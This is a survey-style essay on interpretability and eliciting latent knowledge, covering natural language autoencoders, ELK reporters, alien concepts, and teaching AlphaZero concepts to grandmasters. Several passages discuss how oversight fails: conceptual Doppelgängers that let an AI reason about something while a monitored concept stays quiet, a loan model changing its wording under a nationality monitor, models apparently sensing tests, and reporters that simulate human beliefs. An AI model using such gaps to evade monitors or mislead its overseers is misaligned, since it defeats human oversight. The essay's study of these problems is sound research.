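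Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in this objective makes the text readable or even related in meaning to the activation. For example, if a verbaliser swapped the words "true" and "false" everywhere and its reconstructor swapped them back, the rebuilt activations would not change. CCS has the same weakness when both ends of its scale fit equally well.

Two other features of the training keep the words close to their usual meanings. Before the main training, the verbaliser and reconstructor learn from summaries, written by Claude, of the text the model had been processing. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from how it wrote at that stage, so it would be penalised for swapping "true" and "false". But the summaries connect words with the content of a text, which anyone can check by reading it. They don't show the verbaliser how to correctly describe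 the model's internal processing of that text.

The descriptions have still proved useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies. In another experiment, the model was writing a couplet, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The words therefore kept something like their ordinary meaning when the reconstructor turned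 them into activations, and the edit affected the model as a human reader would expect.

### Whether a good rebuild shows that the words are true

The descriptions also contain falsehoods. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, the NLA's description may include a particular king whom the text never names. Because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the text, they could check the descriptions against it. They found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

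Such a false detail can help the reconstructor. If the activation for a discussion of the dynasty resembles the one for a discussion of the king, naming the king may produce a closer reconstruction than a vague but accurate description would. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training therefore rewards text that identifies an activation, whether or not the text describes it correctly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies exactly one book but gives little information about its contents.

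Chalnev built an independent version of the method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions picked out the right activation from among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Yet simple linear probes classified those same activations better than the descriptions did. Chalnev took the high score mainly as a sign that the conversion to words and back was working, not that the descriptions were good.

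In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that as ordinary NLA training continues, the descriptions become more useful for predicting what a model will do, but also include more details that the context does not support. The ordinary reward gives two descriptions the same score if they lead to the same best guess at the activation, even if one fits many more activations than the other. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, scores a description by the whole range of activations that fit it. On three families of open models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

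Other researchers propose changing how people check the descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares two rebuilds, one from the reconstructor that trained alongside the verbaliser and one from an independent reconstructor. This comparison should expose any private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor it trained with. The paper also judges each claim in a description separately, to guard against descriptions that score well overall because their true claims make up for false ones.

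These checks become harder when a description concerns the model's beliefs. NLAs sometimes describe a model as suspecting that it is being tested, although the model has not said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not verify such a suspicion directly, so they looked at when these descriptions appeared. The descriptions were more common in tests than in real use, and they became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that the NLA is detecting some difference between tests and real use. But the activation might represent only the artificial wording of a test, which would produce the same pattern.

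The couplet experiment has a similar limit. It shows that adding the difference between "mouse" and "rabbit" pushes the model toward a mouse. Adding that difference would probably have had the same effect even if the first description had been wrong about the model's plan, because the reconstructor represents the meanings of both words. The evidence that the model planned a rabbit is strong mainly because earlier work, using another method, had found the same plan in an older model.

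A description can also allow a good reconstruction of a model's activations while leaving out what people wanted to know. Suppose a concept that humans lack explains 1% of the variation in those activations. A verbaliser that never mentioned it would lose at most 0.01 from its score, much less than the 0.2 to 0.4 that the best NLAs fail to recover.

### Recognising truth among the consistent candidates

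An internal check rules out many possible readings of a model's activations, and people then choose among those that pass, often without noticing. They decide which end of a CCS probe's scale means "true". They reject a probe that has learned to detect "Banana" because they know the word has nothing to do with a film review. They give ICM a task description, and Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to confirm that the model has interpreted such instructions as intended. With an NLA, they assume that the English words have their usual meanings, and test this on cases where they can see the text.

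For hidden facts, choosing this way may need very few known answers. Suppose a check leaves 1,000 candidate probes, and developers know the answers to 20 questions. A candidate unrelated to the truth has about one chance in a million of getting all 20 right, so the developers would very probably eliminate every such candidate. Training a probe from scratch would take many more known answers. But a human simulator would also get all 20 right, and if its answers were already perfectly consistent, stricter consistency checks would not expose it.

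People would have no basis even for this partial choice if they lacked the concept. They could not write a pair of statements that asserts and denies it, or describe it to ICM as a task. They might still find a trace of it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that researchers can locate an internal representation, detect when it is active and change it to see what happens, without being able to express what it represents. They would then know that the model was using some distinction, but not whether it was a profound discovery or a quirk of the data.

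People might also reject the right candidate because it does not match the concept they already have. Imagine that the overseers who blame influenza on miasma search a medical AI for a feature that is consistently present in some sickrooms and absent from others. They find one that responds to the virus. It matches their judgement in most foul-smelling sickrooms, so they take it for a miasma detector. Then it responds in a clean, airy room where one guest has a slight cough, and does not respond in a stinking room where nobody is infected. The overseers would count both cases as errors and look for a feature that fitted miasma better.

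## Concepts with no human counterpart

The overseers who looked for miasma had a word that only poorly matched the AI's concept. ARC's announcement of the ELK report described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Until someone establishes that map, an AI can be honest in several incompatible ways, and it knows some things that people cannot ask about.

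### A map from the AI's states to human ones

Let S be the set of states of the world that a person can conceive of, and S′ the set that the AI can represent. An honest reporter needs a map, c, from each state in S′ to the state in S that describes the same situation in human terms. To answer a question, this reporter, called the direct translator, takes the states in S′ to which the AI assigns high probability, applies c to them, and answers from the result.

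Suppose an AI models bacteria, while the doctors it works for know only that people are sometimes sick and sometimes well. It is predicting how Alice will be tomorrow, and it distinguishes four possibilities:

| AI's state | What it describes | Probability | Human state under c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carries strain 1, with symptoms | 30% | Sick |
| B | Carries strain 2, with symptoms | 10% | Sick |
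| C | Carries strain 1, no symptoms | 40% | Well |
| D | Carries neither strain, no symptoms | 20% | Well |

If the doctors ask whether Alice will be sick, the reporter adds up A and B, gets 40%, and honestly answers "probably not".

Every yes-or-no question about Alice's state corresponds to the set of states for which the answer is yes. Four states have 2⁴ = 16 such sets. The doctors' terms don't distinguish A from B or C from D, so only four of the sets have a human counterpart. These are "sick", "well" and two trivial ones, for which the answer is always yes or always no. One of the twelve questions without a human counterpart is whether Alice will be carrying strain 1, which is true in A and C and has a probability of 70%. The doctors have no way to ask this, and the answer about sickness doesn't reveal it, because she is sick in A but well in C.

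Some of what c leaves out has effects that people can observe. Suppose the doctors have a medicine that cures strain 1 and does nothing against strain 2. They can ask whether Alice, if she is sick tomorrow and takes the medicine, will be well next week. The AI gives a 75% probability that she will, since A makes up 30 of the 40 percentage points for sickness. To the doctors, the medicine seems to work at random on about three such patients in four. If the AI could examine each patient, it could predict who would recover, and the doctors could check its predictions without knowing about bacteria. An event that people can't conceive of will usually matter to them because of some effect they can describe. This is a large part of the case for thinking that ontology mismatch may be less dangerous than it sounds.

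The doctors have never had to decide whether someone in state C, who carries an infection but feels fine, is sick. A second map could send C to "sick", and the probability that Alice will be sick would then be 80% instead of 40%. Both reporters pass on the AI's beliefs faithfully, yet one answers "probably not" and the other "probably". The definition of honesty used by Friedl and colleagues doesn't determine which answer is right, because the two maps give "sick" different meanings.

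A reporter might handle this by considering how the doctors would refine the word "sick" if they learned more. If every reasonable refinement gave the same answer, it would give that answer. If they gave different answers, as they do for Alice, it would add a warning that the answer ignores a distinction the doctors don't have. The doctors would then know they were missing something, but not what. The warnings would become more frequent as the AI's understanding moved further from theirs. Rejecting every plan that came with a warning would lose much of the benefit of the AI's knowledge, and ignoring the warnings would mean trusting the AI without oversight.

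It would be worse if the reporter adopted the refined meaning without saying so. It might tell the doctors that Alice is sick because, after years of study, they would come to call carriers sick too. The answer is true by that later standard, but today's doctors would expect to find her in bed with a fever.

### Asking why things look normal

Christiano and colleagues avoid many borderline cases by asking why things look the way they do. They imagine that tiny machines, of a kind no human understands, have entered Bob's brain and influence his neurons. Alice asks him for a random number and he answers "7". They accept "chance" as the reporter's explanation, even if the machines changed which number he picked, because people have no other explanation for such a choice. If she asks for the capital of France and he answers "Paris", people would explain that he learned it and remembers. If part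 of his brain is now hollow and a machine inside it works out the answer, a reporter that gives this ordinary explanation is unambiguously wrong.

They treat physical objects in a similar way. An AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields may have nothing in its model that stays the same from one minute to the next. It should still answer that this is the chair someone sat on a minute ago, because the person's idea of a lasting chair explains why it looks the same now. But if someone has swapped the chair for a copy chosen to look the same, the AI should not say that nothing has happened to the chair, even if the swap used principles that people don't understand.

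On this approach, the reporter only has to avoid giving a familiar explanation where that explanation is false, and never has to describe the alien mechanism. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that such a reporter cannot distinguish ordinary noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. For example, if the machines in Bob's brain slightly biased thousands of his apparently random choices toward some goal, the reporter could attribute each choice to chance and still meet this standard.

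The human simulator also maps a state in S′ to a person's belief, but it does so through the camera's picture. The direct map c loses only the distinctions that people have no concept for, while the simulator also loses those that people understand but can't see in the picture, such as the difference between a real diamond and a perfect fake.

Developers might use this difference to penalise the indirect map. Suppose a thief has put a screen in front of the camera, and in a slightly different case the camera has turned enough to show the screen's edge. Under c, both states map to "fake", but the indirect map jumps from "real" to "fake" as soon as the edge comes into view. To penalise such jumps, developers would have to know which of the AI's states are close to one another. Nobody knows how to define closeness for states they don't understand, and defining it by how similar the situations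 look to a person would reintroduce the indirect map.

### A translator that makes its teacher right

A reporter can also go wrong even when it reads the AI's states accurately and doesn't simulate anyone. In logic, a sentence is true under an interpretation if it is true when its words refer to the things the interpretation assigns them. If words can refer to anything, sentences are easy to make true. Developers who reward a reporter for agreeing with a teacher are in effect searching for an interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true.

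Suppose the teacher correctly labels patients in states A and B as sick and those in C as healthy. All the patients in state D during training are pretending to cough, and he mistakenly labels them sick too. A reporter can fit these labels by taking "sick" to mean "in A, B or D". Under that meaning, all the teacher's labels are true, and the reporter derives them from what the AI really represents. But when it later meets a healthy patient in D who isn't pretending, it calls her sick. Whatever labels the teacher gives the four states, one of the 16 possible meanings makes them all true, and more labels of the same kind will only confirm that meaning.

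A large network has far more internal states than any teacher can label, so many interpretations will fit the available labels. Developers could favour simple interpretations, which should rule out most of the absurd ones, but an interpretation that includes a simple, systematic mistake may also be simple. The pattern of connections inside the network doesn't determine which interpretation is correct either, just as an unlabelled diagram of the solar system could also show the old planetary model of the atom.

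Knowing how a representation came about might help people work out what it refers to. People know what "Neptune" refers to partly because astronomers gave the name to a particular planet in 1846 and passed it on. Researchers who watched a network throughout its training might similarly notice when it learned to recognise cats, label the new structure, and follow it as it changed. This would fail if the structure ever changed too abruptly to follow.

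Christiano and colleagues offer a different reason for hope. They imagine aliens giving people a program that simulates our universe, along with software that turns its states into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules. With the program running, they might need only a few years to work out which parts correspond to people and chairs, and the right match might then be obvious. But Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognising the right match in any model, and they don't have one. They also warn that in the worst case, the best predictive model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber".

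### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Whether trained models really contain concepts that people lack is a separate question, and Pierucci and colleagues put it in terms of sets. M contains the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them, such as sentiment or location. The remainder is

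X = M \ H,

that is, everything in M that is not in H. Pierucci and colleagues call the members of X xeno-representations. For the doctors, the distinction between sick and well would belong to H and the distinction between the two strains to X.

X would exclude much that seems strange about AI, such as doing familiar things far better than any person, having objectionable goals that are easy to describe, or proposing a theory that no scientist would have thought of but any scientist can follow. It would also exclude unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts, since anyone who knows what women and fish are can understand a mermaid.

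Pierucci and colleagues describe one hypothetical case that is harder to classify. A single feature in a model responds to a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture whose apparent subject turns out to be part of the background. People can see that all of these upset an expectation, but the model may be using a more exact distinction that "upset expectation" only roughly describes.

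To study such a feature, researchers first look for some internal structure Z that they can find again in many contexts, and then test whether changing it affects something they can measure in the model's output, Y:

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

Here "do" means that the researchers set the value of Z themselves, and δ is the size of the change. Any large disturbance may alter the output, so Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size. They also recommend testing the effect on data that were not used to find the structure, because researchers who search through thousands of structures will find some that appear to have an effect by luck. People try to say what the structure represents only after these tests. The best candidates for X are structures that behave consistently but whose descriptions all fit poorly or keep changing.

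This procedure can produce candidates but can't confirm that any of them is alien. A description may fit poorly because nobody has yet thought of a better one. The definition of X also depends on which concepts are available to people, so X may include concepts they could learn next year as well as ones they could never learn.

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have mostly found familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a vast universe has shown no sign of aliens. They argue that researchers have mostly searched with human concepts. To fit a probe, researchers need labelled examples of something they can already name, and even with methods that need no labels, they usually judge the results by whether people can make sense of them. This weakens the case against concepts alien to humans but isn't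 evidence for them, because a search that could not have found them would have turned out the same whether or not they exist.

Methods that search a model without starting from human concepts still rely on assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's activations into separate features. Anyone who uses one assumes that each feature is rarely active and that features combine by addition. A sparse autoencoder could miss a concept that the model stored in some other way, or break it into pieces. The opposite error can also occur, as in experiments by Menon and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, where features from sparse autoencoders matched something people could name but had little effect on what the model computed.

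### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions among a model's internal states than descriptions people could give of them. Every description in a fixed language is a finite string of symbols, so someone could in principle number all the descriptions, starting with the shortest. If a model has infinitely many possible internal states, someone could number an endless sequence of them too. They could then define a new property that the first state has exactly when the first description is false of it, the second state has exactly when the second description is false of it, and so on. This property differs from each description on at least one state, so no description in the language matches it. If the language is extended to include the property, the same method produces another property that the extended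 language can't describe.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model has a finite number of possible states. Every property of those states can therefore be described in principle, but most properties have no short description. A tiny network of 30 units that are each either on or off has 2³⁰ states, slightly more than a billion, and a property can include or exclude each of them. A complete list of what a property includes takes one bit per state, or about 134 megabytes. Fewer than one in a thousand properties has a description even 11 bits shorter than that.

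Pierucci and colleagues draw only limited conclusions from this. Nearly all these properties are arbitrary collections of states that the model doesn't track or use. The same calculation applies to 30 light switches, which have as many possible states as the network but no concepts. The distinctions a trained model draws are far from arbitrary. The model computes them with its weights, so the weights and a rule for reading the result together form a finite description of every one. Nobody could learn a concept by reading billions of weights, but the counting argument doesn't address that limit of human understanding. It shows that X could have members, but not how many a trained model has, or whether it has any.

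### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish learnable concepts from alien ones and conjecture that AI systems built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a general form of this idea the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence in a suitable class, given enough time, concise explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak version, they can understand most of it. They compare the principle to the fact that a general-purpose computer can imitate any other. Perhaps minds above a certain threshold can likewise explain anything that another such mind can.

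They offer no arguments for the conjecture and invite others to prove or refute it. They do argue that interpretability research could hardly proceed if it were false, but that shows only how much the research depends on the conjecture. The comparison with computers is suggestive but incomplete, because a person with enough paper and patience could carry out every multiplication in a neural network and reach its answer without understanding why the answer was right. The weak version also offers limited reassurance, since people might understand 99% of what a system does and still fail to understand the concept behind its most important decision.

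The natural abstraction hypothesis is an attempt to explain why different minds should arrive at similar concepts. A box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, capture almost everything about them that matters at a distance. If most of the world can be summarised like this, any mind that must make predictions with limited resources will benefit from finding the same summaries. An AI would then use concepts such as "tree" and "temperature" for the same reason people do, because they are useful ways to divide up the world.

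This makes it less likely that an AI's concepts are entirely alien. But humans may still lack a natural concept, as they lacked the concept of a virus when they blamed influenza on bad air. The hypothesis therefore gives more reason to think that people could eventually learn an AI's concepts than that they already have them. A mind with different senses or tasks might also find different summaries useful.

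If the world pushes minds toward the same concepts, separately trained models should resemble one another. Pierucci and colleagues summarise a dispute about whether they do. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that increasingly capable models come to share one statistical picture of reality, even when trained on different tasks and kinds of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the similarity measures for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall agreement, but the models still agreed about which things are close to each other. Two models might agree that a cat is close to a dog and an oak is close to an elm while disagreeing about where animals lie in relation to trees. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest view the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

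Complete agreement between models would not show that people share their concepts. Two medical AIs could both discover the same strains of bacteria while their doctors only had the concept "sick". Language models might also agree because they learn from similar collections of human writing, rather than because their concepts reflect the world. That common source is a good reason to expect a large overlap with human concepts. One proposal is that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match the responses of human brains. If so, features found in only one model would be a natural place to look for alien concepts, though Pierucci and colleagues treat agreement between models and intelligibility to people as separate questions.

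Smell may be the closest real example of a structure that people use without having adequate words for it. Researchers trained a network to map odorous molecules so that those with similar smells lie close together. Pierucci and colleagues report that the map also predicts how the receptors, brains and behaviour of distantly related animals respond to odours. The network learned something real and general that people could test before they had names for its dimensions. But people can smell, so the map covers something they already experience and doesn't show that a network can have a concept beyond human reach.

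### The part of a model that can become words

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, a method for finding patterns in a model's activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in its output. For example, a pattern that made "rabbit" more likely several words ahead would count, even if the next word was something else. They call the representations found this way J-space, and liken it to a global workspace, a term from theories of consciousness for a place where information becomes available to many mental processes at once. Pierucci and colleagues describe J-space as a specific part of the model's internal activity that can influence what the model reports.

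This lets researchers study how much of a model's activity the model could put into words. It might also help reveal hidden facts, since a model could hold a familiar idea in J-space without mentioning it. But J-space doesn't separate human concepts from alien ones. Some of the activity outside it may concern ordinary things that the model uses but can't readily put into words, much as people keep their balance on a bicycle without being able to explain how.

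A concept inside J-space may also be less familiar than the words the lens shows for it. If the medical AI had learned to speak from texts written before anyone knew of bacteria, its representation of strain 1 could not make the words "strain 1" more likely, because the AI would never have learned them in that sense. The representation might instead make "fever" and "cough" more likely, and a researcher reading those words would conclude that the AI was thinking about symptoms. The lens could show that the representation leads to speech, but the words would be only the nearest ones the AI had.

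Pierucci and colleagues consider a stronger case, in which a model tries to report everything relevant about one of its representations and people have full access to its internal state. It might list the inputs that activate the representation, the other representations closest to it, and what happens when researchers strengthen it. People could learn all of this and still lack a matching concept. Whether they could build one from such a list is partly an empirical question. Researchers have begun to study it by teaching chess concepts to expert players.

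### New ideas that change the old ones

A map between an AI's states and human ones can also go out of date, because a mind that keeps learning adds new concepts. One of the two kinds of addition, endosystemic novelty, fits in beside what is already there, like a new word or the skill of opening a car door. If the medical AI discovers a third strain of bacteria, the table for Alice needs another row or two, and the rest stays the same.

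Diasystemic novelty changes how the whole mind works. A person who makes a habit of checking the boundaries of every problem will think differently about law, cooking and mathematics, although no single fact has changed. Suppose the medical AI stops sorting patients by strain and starts to treat patients, bacteria and the weather as one continuous process. States A to D might then no longer exist in its model. The doctors' word "sick" would keep its meaning, but the map connecting it to the AI's states would no longer apply to anything.

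Even concepts that appear unchanged can start to play a different role in reasoning. Suppose a mind that has always tolerated contradictions begins to reject them. Each sentence it accepts now rules out many others, so accepting a sentence means more than it did before. People usually follow one another's thinking by going through similar thoughts themselves, which works because they share so much background. If the background changes, someone may still understand a particular concept but wrongly predict how the AI will use it.

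This is a serious problem for the plan to label a network's representations as they form. The labels would remain fairly accurate under endosystemic novelty, but diasystemic novelty might invalidate many of them at once without any obvious sign. AI that finds new ways of thinking, which is the kind people most want, is also the most likely to cause diasystemic novelty. Nobody has shown how often such changes happen when real models are trained, and people might still be able to follow a change that was gradual enough.

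### A second concept doing the same work

Suppose researchers have found an AI's concept of a coffee cup and monitor it to detect whenever the AI makes plans about coffee cups. *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* describes how this can fail if the AI has a second, unmonitored concept that serves some of the same purposes. The AI could calculate how to move an object of a certain shape and density across a table without connecting the calculation with coffee. The researchers would see no activity in the concept they were monitoring, although the AI was in effect thinking about the cup.

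People have conceptual Doppelgängers too. For a long time they had separate ideas of the evening star and the morning star, not knowing that both were Venus. An official may think about a subject one way for press conferences and another way for making decisions. A student who can picture how to undo a rotation, and who has written a program that inverts matrices, may not notice when the program gives an answer that the picture shows is wrong. None of these people need be hiding anything, because two ways of thinking about one thing can develop separately without the person ever connecting them.

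Researchers could search for Doppelgängers by looking for other activity that carries much the same information as the concept they already know. This search might expose an AI that displayed innocent thoughts while using a complete copy of the concept elsewhere for its actual reasoning. It would be less likely to find a Doppelgänger that covered only part of the original, was spread across many other skills, or existed only briefly, when the AI assembled it from simpler pieces. A Doppelgänger built from alien concepts, which categorise the world differently from ours, would be especially hard to recognise. For example, people who understand coffee cups may still fail to notice an alien way of dealing with them.

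Trying to suppress a concept may create Doppelgängers. If developers punish an AI whenever its concept of X is active, but X remains useful for its task, training will favour any other route to the same results. The loan-assessing model that Smith and colleagues discuss may have done something like this when its monitor penalised mentions of nationality, though nobody knows whether a second concept caused its change of language. *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* argues that this could happen, but reports no experiments of its own to measure how often it does.

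In the maze, researchers could look for a Doppelgänger by erasing the network's known representation of the cheese, moving the cheese, and seeing whether the network still ran to it. If it did, it must have had another way of tracking the cheese. They could run this test because they knew where the cheese was and what running toward it looked like. If they erased a representation of something they had no concept of, they would not know which behaviour should disappear.

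## Teaching people a concept the AI has learned

The doctors who know only "sick" and "well" cannot ask whether Alice will be carrying strain 1, but they could learn what a strain of bacteria is. They could then ask the question and perhaps find their own ways to check the answer. However, only the AI has the concept, so the doctors would somehow have to learn it from the AI.

### New chess ideas for world champions

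Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, lists reasons to doubt that anyone could learn from a superhuman machine. People may not know whether the machine is superhuman, which experts to teach, or how to tell whether an expert has learned something. In chess, game results show whether the machine is superhuman and which players to teach, and a teacher can test whether those players have learned something by giving them new positions.

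Google DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess better than any person and learned only by playing against itself, yet it arrived at many of the ideas people use. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict many human chess concepts accurately from its activations. The overlap may be smaller in a network's deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues read human concepts from another strong chess network with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones.

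In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title.

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search follows many possible continuations before the program picks a move. The researchers could therefore compare the continuation that the program preferred with others that it had considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that it corresponded to a direction in the network's activations. They looked for a vector v that satisfied

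v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t,

where z⁺ₜ is one layer's activations after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected one. If the program was avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality ran the other way. Many vectors can meet these conditions (the all-zero vector does so trivially, so it doesn't count). The researchers wanted the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which sets most of the weights to zero. They added conditions from continuations that left the preferred line at later moves, so that fewer vectors would fit by accident. Nobody had to name a concept or label a position.

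The researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on chess's Elo rating scale, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one. The disagreements therefore pointed to things AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

Some of the resulting vectors applied only to a single position or represented ideas that players already had, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another AI, the student, could learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it to copy the final version's moves in some of those positions, then tested it on the others. These students improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's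 games. The first filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers took activations from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. Grandmasters may know ideas that rarely come up in their games, so passing the second filter is evidence of novelty but not proof.

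Each grandmaster then worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lessons | Solved after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
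| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call this statistically significant and give a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, results this mixed imply a standard error of at least 0.3. That would make the evidence weaker than their figure suggests, though the gain may still be more than luck.

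One puzzle shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, where a black pawn advanced to chase it away, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The bishop took two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one, but the pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White stood better after this sacrifice, but would have been losing if the pawn had stayed on its original square. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

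Strong players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice material, but combining these ideas in such a position was new. Pierucci and colleagues would not count an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts as alien. The champions may have learned it from so few examples because it was close to what they already knew.

It is hard to say exactly what the grandmasters learned. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together, and Schut and colleagues could not state precisely what the puzzles for this concept had in common. The grandmasters may simply have started looking for stranger moves. The researchers tested for this general effect in the AI students by training some of them on random positions, but they did not give any grandmasters random AlphaZero moves to study. The researchers think the effect is less likely in top players, who routinely look for non-obvious ideas,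 and they present the study as a proof of concept.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can learn from positions alone, so the researchers did not have to describe the concepts. In most fields, though, people need to talk about an idea to use it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin new words for what machines have learned. For example, they would write "sentimentₘ" for a feature in a network that roughly tracks whether a text is positive. The unfamiliar name reminds researchers that the feature probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have not yet found. Such a name might have helped the overseers who mistook a virus detector for a faulty miasma detector.

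Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may always be able to describe a new concept with a long combination of existing words, but point out that without the word "house", it would be awkward to talk about houses or to form words such as "houseboat". They also accept that a name only lets people refer to a concept. To understand the concept, people need some way of learning it, and it must be within reach of what they already know.

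Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words into a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers added an embedding for each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. They added "Give me a … answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in the gap, and adjusted the word's embedding until the model favoured answers that showed the word's intended concept over its usual answers.

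They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, much as Burns and colleagues scored their student models. For example, the model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, the training examples for "single-sentence" averaged 1.2, and the new word closed 98% of that gap. The average over seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, was 92%, but the word for long answers closed only 36%.

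The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant. They tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average. The first single-word synonym the model gave closed 25%, and the best one closed 39%.

A description can pass this check without helping a person. In an informal experiment, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because people would not expect it to mean "short". The check shows how a description affects a model, so researchers would need a separate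 test of what a person learns from it.

Most of these words taught the model concepts the researchers already understood, such as short or flattering answers. Teaching people a concept from the model requires examples of something they don't yet understand. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to this with a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability. They could use that model's probabilities to select the training examples without knowing why those answers were more probable.

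### Testing understanding by prediction

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want the model itself to teach. It would track what a student knows and where she is confused, and adapt its explanations during the conversation. The paper's hypothetical example is a chess model that introduces a concept named "super_chess_37", sets puzzles slightly beyond the player's current ability, and answers her questions.

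In this approach, a student has understood a concept if she can predict the AI's verdicts when it applies the concept to new cases. She doesn't have to define the concept, so the test suits concepts like AlphaZero's that nobody can put neatly into words. It also catches explanations that sound convincing but teach nothing.

Suppose a medical AI applies an unfamiliar label to 30% of patients, and a doctor is taught to predict which ones. She could be right 70% of the time by always predicting "no", so she has to do clearly better than that. If she is right about 95 of 100 new patients, she has learned something about how the AI uses the label. But if every labelled patient in the lessons and the test has a fever, and few others do, she could pass by looking only for fever. Researchers could guard against this by teaching several doctors separately and finding patients they disagree about.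 The AI's labels for those patients would show which doctors had learned the wrong rule.

The researchers also need a reliable way to obtain c(x). For AlphaZero, they could run the program and see which move it played. If c is a known direction in a network, they can compute c(x) from the activations. If they can only ask the AI, the student learns to predict what the AI reports, which may differ from the concept it uses.

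### When the AI chooses the lessons

Even a perfect score on this test shows only that a person can predict how the AI will apply a label. Suppose the AI that predicts society from principles about memes teaches its overseers to recognise "stable" campaigns. After a month, they correctly predict its label for 98% of new campaigns. They could do this equally well whether "stable" means that a campaign will do no lasting harm, means that nobody will object to it until it is too late, or reflects an unimportant quirk in the training data.

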